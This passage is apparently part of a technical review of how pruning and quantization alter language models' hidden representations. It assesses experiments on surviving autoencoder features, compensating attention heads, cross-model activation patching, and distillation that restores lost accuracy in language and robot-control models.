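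The autoencoder training may also have produced the pattern. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random seeds shared only 1% to 4% of their features, yet autoencoders for two different models shared 71%. The likely reason is that all these comparisons used one seed as the reference, so both autoencoders may have started with the same random directions. Training adjusts a feature mostly when it is active. A rare feature could therefore stay close to its starting point in both autoencoders and count as a survivor, whatever pruning did to the model. Comparing autoencoders trained from different seeds would test this.

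The researchers tested whether surviving features have more effect on the model's output by switching off one feature at a time, inserting the rebuilt hidden state into the model and measuring how far its next-token probabilities moved. The 100 best-matched features and the 100 worst-matched had almost identical effects. In the dense Gemma 3 1B, the KL divergence was 0.695 for one group and 0.696 for the other, and the difference was at most 1.2% in all six comparisons. They conclude that survival doesn't predict causal importance.

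The conclusion may be right, but the test was probably too insensitive to support it. In this model, the autoencoder failed to capture 37% of the variance in the hidden states, so inserting a rebuilt state would change the probabilities even with every feature switched on. If most of the 0.695 comes from that error, any two groups of features would look alike. Comparing against a rebuilt state that keeps every feature would show the effect of a single feature more clearly.

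Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, avoided the matching problem by applying one autoencoder, trained on the dense model, to both the dense and compressed models. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activations on the same tokens before and after compression had a correlation above 0.9. Rounding Gemma 2 2B's weights to 7 bits improved perplexity by 5.6%, yet 18.7% of the active features fell below this threshold. None had a correlation below 0.5, so these features were degraded but not lost.

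Duan also compared 6-bit quantization with magnitude pruning that raised perplexity by a similar amount. In Gemma, 49% of features did not survive quantization and 61% did not survive pruning. The overlap between these two groups (the features in both, divided by those in either) was 0.79. Groups of these sizes would have an overlap of about 0.37 if they were unrelated, and 0.79 is the highest possible value. Pruning therefore also damaged nearly every feature that quantization damaged.

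A feature's peak activation in the dense model was the best single predictor of whether it survived. Under 6-bit quantization, 5% of features in the weakest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the strongest. Wang and Bagci found a similar pattern in answers, with small-margin tasks failing first. In both cases, a similar amount of noise harms a weak signal more than a strong one.

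Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, explain why some pruning methods disturb features more than others. If pruning changes a layer's weights by ΔW, the average squared change in its output is

ε² = Σ λ_i ‖ΔW v_i‖²

where v_i are the principal directions of the layer's input and λ_i measures how strongly the input varies along each. Magnitude pruning ignores λ_i, Wanda takes account of the size of each input coordinate, and SparseGPT also uses the correlations between coordinates. This is the same order in which they found the autoencoders to keep working, with SparseGPT best.

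A small ε² doesn't guarantee that an ability survives, because ε², like CKA, is insensitive to low-variance directions. For the same change in weights, a direction with a hundredth of the variance contributes only a hundredth as much to ε². Gupte and colleagues also found the middle layers most sensitive to pruning, whereas in GPT-2 CKA was lowest in the late layers. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the first concerns how well an autoencoder still works at each layer and the second concerns how much the hidden states have changed by that depth.

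### How the rest of the model compensates

Even when pruning damages a circuit, the answer may survive because other components make up for the loss. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this on the name task. They switched off the heads that retrieve the right name and compared the contribution those heads had lost, D, with the fall in Mary's lead at the output, H:

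H = D − R − B − N

R is the repair from suppression heads, which normally reduce Mary's score but reduce it less when the signal for her name is weaker. B is the change in what all other heads and feedforward blocks contribute, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, switching off ten heads triggered a repair of 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from the suppression heads, 0.51 from the other components and 0.14 from normalisation.

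The Pythia models suit comparisons across sizes because they were all trained on the same text in the same order. In the table, a negative loss means Mary's lead grew. The last two columns show the results when Gupta and colleagues held some heads at their original outputs so that those heads could not compensate.

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Lead lost | Lead lost, backup heads held | Lead lost, backup and suppression heads held |
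|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models repaired all of the damage, while the three larger ones lost between 54% and 68% of the removed contribution at the output. Most of the change comes between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, so it looks more like a step than a steady trend.

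This is partly because smaller models suppress the right name more strongly to begin with. At 410 million parameters, the suppression heads lower Mary's lead by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 at 12 billion, so there is more suppression to release. Gupta and colleagues counted two suppression heads in each model and may have missed others in the larger ones. Any missed heads would change how they divide the repair between components, but not the total loss.

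Backup heads still help in the largest model, where holding selected ones at their original outputs increased the loss by 0.30. Attention heads outside the damaged and suppression groups added a net of only 0.07 logits, possibly because some of the other heads changed in the opposite direction and offset the backup heads' help.

The evidence for compression itself is more mixed. When Gupta and colleagues quantized the retrieval heads to 4 bits, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest. When they pruned half of all heads at random, repair declined with model size for the masks that removed the most retrieval heads, but showed no steady trend for ordinary random masks. In all these experiments they left the suppression heads intact, which real pruning would not do.

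Larger models do not necessarily lose more abilities at a given sparsity. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Wanda harmed LLaMA-2-70B far less than LLaMA-7B at the same sparsity. Gupta and colleagues compared the effects of equal damage to one circuit, but the same sparsity may do less damage to a circuit in a larger model. Losing half a logit also rarely changes the answer when the logit for "Mary" leads by about 4.

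Compensation makes geometric measurements harder to interpret. Backup heads respond to pruning by changing their outputs in a way that protects the answer, but a comparison of head outputs before and after pruning counts this change the same way as damage.

### Copying dense hidden states into a compressed model

The GPT-2 version that prefers John shows how a direct test of a geometric explanation could work. Researchers would run the dense model on the sentence and save its hidden state at the second "John" after, for example, layer 6. They would then run the pruned model on the same sentence, replace its hidden state at that position with the saved one, and let the remaining pruned layers continue. The result is the share of the lost lead that returns:

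recovery = (lead after copying − pruned lead) / (dense lead − pruned lead)

The dense model's lead is 2.94 and the pruned model's is −2.48, so raising the pruned model's lead to zero would recover 46% of the gap. A high recovery would show that the later layers still work and that the error comes from something in the damaged hidden state they receive.

Copying a whole hidden state can't identify what that something is. To test a single direction u of length 1, researchers would restore only the component along it:

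h′ = h_pruned + [u · (h_dense − h_pruned)] u

If this restored Mary's lead and an equally large change along a random direction did not, the damage to u would be a cause of the failure. Copying the pruned model's component into the dense model should then make the dense model choose John. *Weight Patching* (2026) calls it cross-model activation patching when activations are copied between two models that process the same input. Faumi and Sumanathilaka patched between sentences, not between models, so their explanation for the wrong name still needs this test.

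Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, ran the whole-state version on quantized models. They used prompts such as "The capital of [country] is" and selected facts that the original Llama 3.1 8B knew but its 4-bit version got wrong. Copying the original model's hidden state at the subject's last token into an early layer of the 4-bit model made it much more likely to answer correctly, so its later layers could still use good information. The same operation had almost no effect on a 2-bit model, whose later layers could no longer use that information.

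CKA was consistent with this result, since the 4-bit hidden states kept most of their similarity to the originals and the 2-bit ones kept almost none. But the 4-bit states were similar even on the questions the model failed, so CKA detected the total breakdown but not the individual wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues replaced complete hidden states, so their experiment doesn't show which directions carried the missing information.

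Feng and colleagues' work on lost components comes closest to tracing this damage in pruned language models. They pruned LLaMA-7B to 50% sparsity with Wanda and ran the dense and pruned models on 1,000 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ. For selected attention heads, they subtracted the pruned output from the dense one and found the principal directions of the difference. Adding back the ten largest components, each at its average size, restored these heads' preference for the right answer to about its level in the dense model and improved the pruned model's final accuracy.

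Feng and colleagues added the average difference, so each head received the same vector for every question. A constant vector can correct a general shift, such as a new bias towards "no", but it can't supply information about a particular question. They also found that some minor components helped more than the largest one, which would support the view that variance is a poor guide to importance. However, they first multiplied the minor components by 1,000, so they were no longer just restoring what pruning had removed.

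The full method learns the size of every component, along with a free bias vector, by training on instructions. It raised mean accuracy on seven tests from 54.1% to 58.8%, compared with 60.0% for the dense model. Training the bias vector alone reached 57.1%. The remaining 1.7 points must come from how the training proceeds rather than from the lost directions, because a head's components together span its entire output space, so the bias could have learned the same vectors. Training also did more than restore what was lost, since the repaired model scored higher than the dense one on one of the tests (69.7% against 66.8%).

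In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) took a single direction that controls refusals in the dense model and wrote it into the weights of pruned Llama models. This partly restored the pruned models' tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Restoring weights instead of hidden states has recovered lost accuracy in an image model. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), pruning a vision transformer lowered its accuracy on pictures of American alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring the pruned weights inside the circuit for that class, which contains 16.7% of the model's nodes, brought accuracy back to 92%. This class had the largest drop, so the recovery may be smaller for others. The result ties the loss to a particular circuit but doesn't show which change in the hidden states was responsible.

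A single direction can also help without coming from the dense model. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied pruned models that write out long reasoning before they answer. On mathematics problems that the dense version of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had solved, raising sparsity from 50% to 60% increased the share of wrong final answers only from 4.5% to 5.4%, but increased the share of attempts that never finished from 3.8% to 16.8%. Many of the unfinished attempts got stuck in loops. On a set of harder problems, allowing four times as much text hardly improved accuracy.

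At 60% sparsity, 41% of the unfinished attempts already contained the right answer. The pruned model could also still identify a good place to stop. Given the dense model's reasoning up to the point where that model had finished, it assigned a 92% probability to the end-of-reasoning marker. At 70% sparsity, that probability fell to 4%.

Nguyen and colleagues then had pruned models continue the same partial solutions many times. They averaged the hidden states of continuations that finished and subtracted the average for those that didn't. These directions were similar at different sparsities, with cosines of at least 0.87 between 50% and 70% sparsity in the 7-billion-parameter model. Adding the direction to the hidden states while the models wrote made them finish more often and raised accuracy in six models, in both mathematics and programming.

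The gain shows that the pruned models lost some of their accuracy because they failed to stop, and that moving hidden states along one direction can reduce this failure. It doesn't show that pruning caused the failure by damaging that direction, because Nguyen and colleagues derived the direction from the pruned models' outputs. The same intervention might also help a dense model that rambles. A test of whether pruning shifted the hidden states along this direction would compare the dense and pruned models' positions along it, then restore only the difference.

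## Whether restoring similarity restores ability

If a compressed model loses an ability because compression distorted its hidden states, training that restores the ability should bring the hidden states back towards the original model's. Preventing their return should also prevent the recovery. *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both predictions, using CKA to measure similarity. A pruned model regained half of its lost science score with almost no rise in CKA, and quantized models kept most of their gains when training forced CKA much lower. Training pruned models to match the original's hidden states can help, but this may depend on whether the parts that use those states can adapt.

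### Retraining on the original model's outputs

Recovery training aims to repair a damaged model through further training. Some methods target hidden states. *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact* (2026) describes one called layerwise distillation, in which researchers remove all but the last layer in a block of consecutive layers. They then train the remaining layer to turn the block's original input hidden state into its original output hidden state.

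Other methods use only the original model's outputs. According to *Nemotron-H* (2025), Nvidia used this approach to repair a model it had cut from 56 billion to 47 billion parameters. In *Self-Data Distillation for Recovering Quality in Pruned Large Language Models* (2024), Thangarasa, Venkatesh and colleagues trained the pruned model on answers written by the unpruned model.

Liu and colleagues also train on outputs. The damaged model is the student and writes an answer. The undamaged model is the teacher and assigns its own probabilities to each next token. Training then reduces

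Σ q × log(q/p)

where q is the student's probability for a token and p the teacher's. The usual distillation loss has p and q the other way round. In this version, the loss is largest when the student favours tokens to which the teacher gives a very low probability.

This loss has no term for hidden states. According to the realignment hypothesis, retraining nevertheless moves the student's hidden states back towards the teacher's, and this movement restores the ability. To test this, Liu and colleagues measured CKA between student and teacher at the last hidden layer, before and after retraining.

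### Recovery without a rise in CKA

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Gemma-4-12B on a science question test and a tool use test. Liu and colleagues retrained a separate copy of the damaged model for each test.

| Damage | Test | Original | Damaged | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning, 50% | Science | 52.66 | 40.24 | 46.55 |
| Pruning, 50% | Tooluse | 51.55 | 51.55 | 60.82 |
| Quantization, 4-bit | Science | 52.66 | 51.08 | 59.17 |
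| Quantization, 4-bit | Tooluse | 51.55 | 40.21 | 52.58 |

On Science, retraining the pruned model recovered 51% of the lost accuracy, but CKA rose only from 0.792 to 0.799, 3% of the way back to 1. On Tooluse, accuracy rose by 9.27 points while CKA fell from 0.666 to 0.541. Liu and colleagues present this as recovery without realignment.

But pruning had not lowered the Tooluse score, so there was nothing to recover. The model learned something new, which could well move its hidden states away from the original's. The gain also amounts to only nine questions out of 97. The counterexample is therefore weaker than Liu and colleagues suggest. Their results at 40% sparsity are more convincing, because pruning had lowered both scores and CKA fell slightly as the model recovered.

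The pruning results count against CKA as an explanation, but retraining could still have repaired the representation geometry. For example, it could have restored a low-variance direction that science answers depend on, which would hardly change CKA. Liu and colleagues also calculated CKA over all the tokens of the prompt and the correct answer, so a repair at the token where the model answers could have had little effect on the result.

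Some repairs can't change CKA at the point where they are applied. For example, Feng and colleagues added fixed vectors to attention heads, but CKA subtracts the mean, which cancels any vector that is the same for every input. Yet this repair raised LLaMA-13B's mean accuracy from 59.4% to 62.5%, almost the dense model's 62.6%. CKA could still change in later layers, which respond to the added vectors differently depending on the input.

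### When the student overtakes its teacher

Retraining also raised the quantized model above its original scores. Quantization had lowered its Science score by only 1.6 points, but retraining raised it by 8.1, so at least four fifths of that gain can't be recovery.

A student can outperform its teacher here because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the method relies on the teacher's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. These examples presumably let the teacher guide the student towards answers that the teacher would not give without them. This makes the method useful but complicates the test of the hypothesis. A model can improve by learning a new skill or by regaining an old one, and there is reason to expect a return to its earlier geometry only in the second case.

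For comparison, Liu and colleagues studied forgetting, in which a model loses one skill while learning another. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Science and then on Tooluse, which lowered its Science score. They then retrained it on Science with one of two teachers, the base model or the model from the end of the first round of Science training.

| Stage | Science accuracy | CKA with the Science-trained model |
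|---|---|---|
| After training on Science | 59.96% | 1 |
| After training on Tooluse | 37.87% | 0.977 |
| Retrained with the base model as teacher | 61.54% | 0.991 |
| Retrained with the Science-trained model as teacher | 65.48% | 0.988 |

Accuracy and CKA fell together and recovered together, as the hypothesis predicts. But the student that learned from the Science-trained model reached higher accuracy than the one that learned from the base model, even though its hidden states were slightly less similar to the Science-trained model's. The base model itself scored only 30.77% on Science, so its student clearly surpassed it. The two students' final CKA scores differ by only 0.003, which is too little to support any theory about the teachers.

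### Forcing CKA down

A correlation between CKA and accuracy can't show which depends on the other, so Liu and colleagues intervened. They added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = output-matching loss + λ × CKA(student, teacher)

The larger λ is, the harder training pushes the student's hidden states away from the teacher's. If recovery depends on realignment, the penalty should prevent recovery.

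In quantized Qwen3.5-9B, the penalty lowered CKA from 0.988 to 0.334. The average gain on Science over three runs fell from 8.28 to 6.71 points, with standard deviations of 1.5 to 1.8 points. The scores listed for the individual runs imply a larger drop, from 8.87 to 6.12. All three runs gained less with the penalty, so the penalty probably did reduce the gain. But the model still kept 69% or 81% of its gain, depending on which figures are used, after losing most of its measured similarity to the teacher.

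Quantization had barely changed CKA, which was still 0.987 before retraining, and ordinary retraining raised it by only 0.001. A return to the teacher's geometry, as measured by CKA, can therefore hardly explain a gain of 8 points. This also means that the penalty imposed a new distortion, far larger than the one quantization had caused, rather than blocking a return. Most of the gain remained despite that distortion.

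A single run on quantized Gemma provides a further check, because Liu and colleagues tried two penalty strengths.

| λ | Science gain | Science CKA | Tooluse gain | Tooluse CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.09 | 0.868 | 12.37 | 0.785 |
| 0.1 | 5.13 | 0.139 | 10.31 | 0.399 |
| 0.3 | 2.17 | 0.122 | 9.27 | 0.460 |

On Science, the weaker penalty lowered CKA by 0.73 and the gain by 2.96 points. Tripling λ lowered CKA by only another 0.02, but the gain fell by another 2.96 points. On Tooluse, tripling λ raised CKA slightly, but the gain still fell, though only by one question. The drops in gain follow the strength of the penalty more closely than they follow CKA.

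The penalty may simply interfere with learning. Liu and colleagues describe the distance between the student's and teacher's outputs as stable, but it rose with λ on both tests, from 0.103 to 0.111 on Science. Training on Science lasted only about 166 steps, and a step that also has to lower CKA could improve the answers less.

The penalty also weakened recovery from forgetting on average, though not in every run. Liu and colleagues did not try it on pruned models, where the question matters most. They also describe their results inconsistently. According to the abstract and conclusion, the realignment hypothesis holds for quantization and forgetting but not for pruning, while according to the section that introduces the hypothesis, it holds only for quantization. The experimental setup heading still includes a note that the details need confirmation, so the paper seems unfinished.

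### What a penalty on CKA can prove

A model can lower its CKA without changing any of its answers. Suppose that the teacher's hidden states contain one feature, grammatical number, with a variance of 1. The student keeps this feature and adds an unrelated one with a variance of 3, in a direction that the output head ignores. The student still chooses between "is" and "are" exactly as the teacher does, but CKA falls to

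1 / √(1 + 3²) ≈ 0.32

The penalty lowered CKA in Qwen to about this level. Training a student with such a penalty could easily produce this kind of change, because the output-matching loss favors changes that preserve the student's answers.

Davari and colleagues used a loss with the same two parts to change the CKA between their image classifier's layers, and accuracy barely fell. In one of the altered networks, training had moved the representations of a group of images from a single class away from those of all the other images. Such a shift doesn't change a later layer's output if that layer's weights are at right angles to the shift.

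Davari and colleagues reduced the weight on CKA whenever accuracy fell too far, while Liu and colleagues kept their weight, λ, fixed. Adjusting λ similarly and training for longer might remove the remaining loss in the quantized models. If it did, CKA would have no role in their recovery. If some loss remained however long the models were trained, that would be better evidence that some of the geometry matters.

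The experiment is therefore much better at disproving the hypothesis than at supporting it. If a model recovers while its CKA stays low, then recovery doesn't require a high CKA, but a model may also fail to recover because the penalty damaged something else. A useful control would apply an equally strong penalty to a property of the hidden states unrelated to the teacher. Another would hold CKA at its post-compression level, which would prevent realignment without adding new damage.

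*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) also shows mathematically that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar ones. Networks that have to tolerate noise in their weights have much less freedom and must use representations suited to the task. Similar geometry may therefore be better evidence of how robustly a network computes its answers than of which answers it gives. This could be one reason why quantization, which adds rounding errors to the weights, behaves differently from pruning, but Liu and colleagues did not test the robustness of their retrained models.

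### Matching hidden states on purpose

The opposite intervention trains a pruned model to make its hidden states more like the original's. *Recovering Aggressively Pruned Vision-Language-Action Models with Offline Hidden-State Distillation* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2026) does this with two models that control robots, OpenVLA-OFT and CogACT. In each, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters processes camera images and a written instruction, and an action head turns the resulting hidden states into movements.

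They removed attention heads and neurons from the language model but kept its hidden states the same length. They then retrained each pruned model to produce the right movements, with or without an extra loss penalizing the squared difference between its hidden states and the original's. The table shows the percentage of simulated tasks the models completed.

| Language model parameters removed | CogACT, no extra loss | CogACT, extra loss | OpenVLA-OFT, no extra loss | OpenVLA-OFT, extra loss |
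|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 75.8 | 75.2 | 90.2 | 91.9 |
| 45% | 72.0 | 74.9 | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| 63% | 61.6 | 71.9 | 87.6 | 89.7 |
| 72% | 46.5 | 68.6 | 87.9 | 90.1 |
| 81% | 36.6 | 56.2 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| 89% | 31.9 | 45.8 | 76.7 | 74.7 |

The unpruned models scored 67.2% and 93.2%. Up to 45% pruning, the extra loss made no significant difference. Beyond that, it helped CogACT a great deal and OpenVLA-OFT a little, but the benefit to OpenVLA-OFT disappeared at the highest levels of pruning.

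Kim and colleagues also checked that the extra loss had changed the hidden states. On tasks outside the training data, the mean squared distance between the pruned and original CogACT's hidden states was 0.61 without the loss and 0.14 with it. Faster learning doesn't explain the benefit. At 81%, with triple the training time, the pruned CogACT was still more than 23 points below the original without the loss and 3.9 points below it with the loss.

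The difference between the two models may come from their action heads. Kim and colleagues retrained the action head in OpenVLA-OFT but froze it in CogACT. A frozen action head, like a frozen probe, can only read hidden states in their original form. The pruned CogACT therefore had to reproduce the vector that its action head was trained to read, while OpenVLA-OFT's action head could adapt to a different one. If this explanation is right, restoring the geometry matters most when the component that reads the hidden states is frozen.

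The two models differ in other ways too. OpenVLA-OFT trained for 5,000 steps with the extra loss applied to 56 hidden states, while CogACT trained for 1,200 steps with the loss applied to a single vector. When Kim and colleagues removed whole layers instead, the loss again helped CogACT more, which they attribute to the difficulty of matching so many positions in OpenVLA-OFT. Comparing a frozen action head with a retrained one in the same model would separate the effect of the action head from these other differences.

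The extra loss also gives the student more information from its teacher, whether or not the geometry matters. Kim and colleagues compared this loss with matching the teacher's movements, but only at 45%, where every method worked about equally well. They would need to repeat the comparison at 72% or 81% to show that hidden states are a better target than outputs.

*Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (Huang, Thede and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit in models that answer questions about images. Fine-tuning combined with a hidden-state loss gave the best recovery across pruning levels. After light pruning, however, it was enough to retrain only the projector, a small network that converts image features into inputs for the language model. Light pruning had mostly harmed the connection between images and language, which could be repaired without changing the language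 model's damaged weights.

A model can also regain its score on familiar tasks without regaining all of its ability to handle altered ones. Kim and colleagues removed 45% of OpenVLA-OFT's language model in three ways, choosing the parts to remove by their estimated effect on the robot's movements, by weight magnitude or at random. After retraining with the hidden-state loss, the three versions completed 90.0%, 90.5% and 87.4% of the familiar tasks, and 63.4%, 58.6% and 50.1% of altered versions of such tasks. The first two performed almost equally well on familiar tasks, but the choice of parts to remove still affected how well they handled altered ones.
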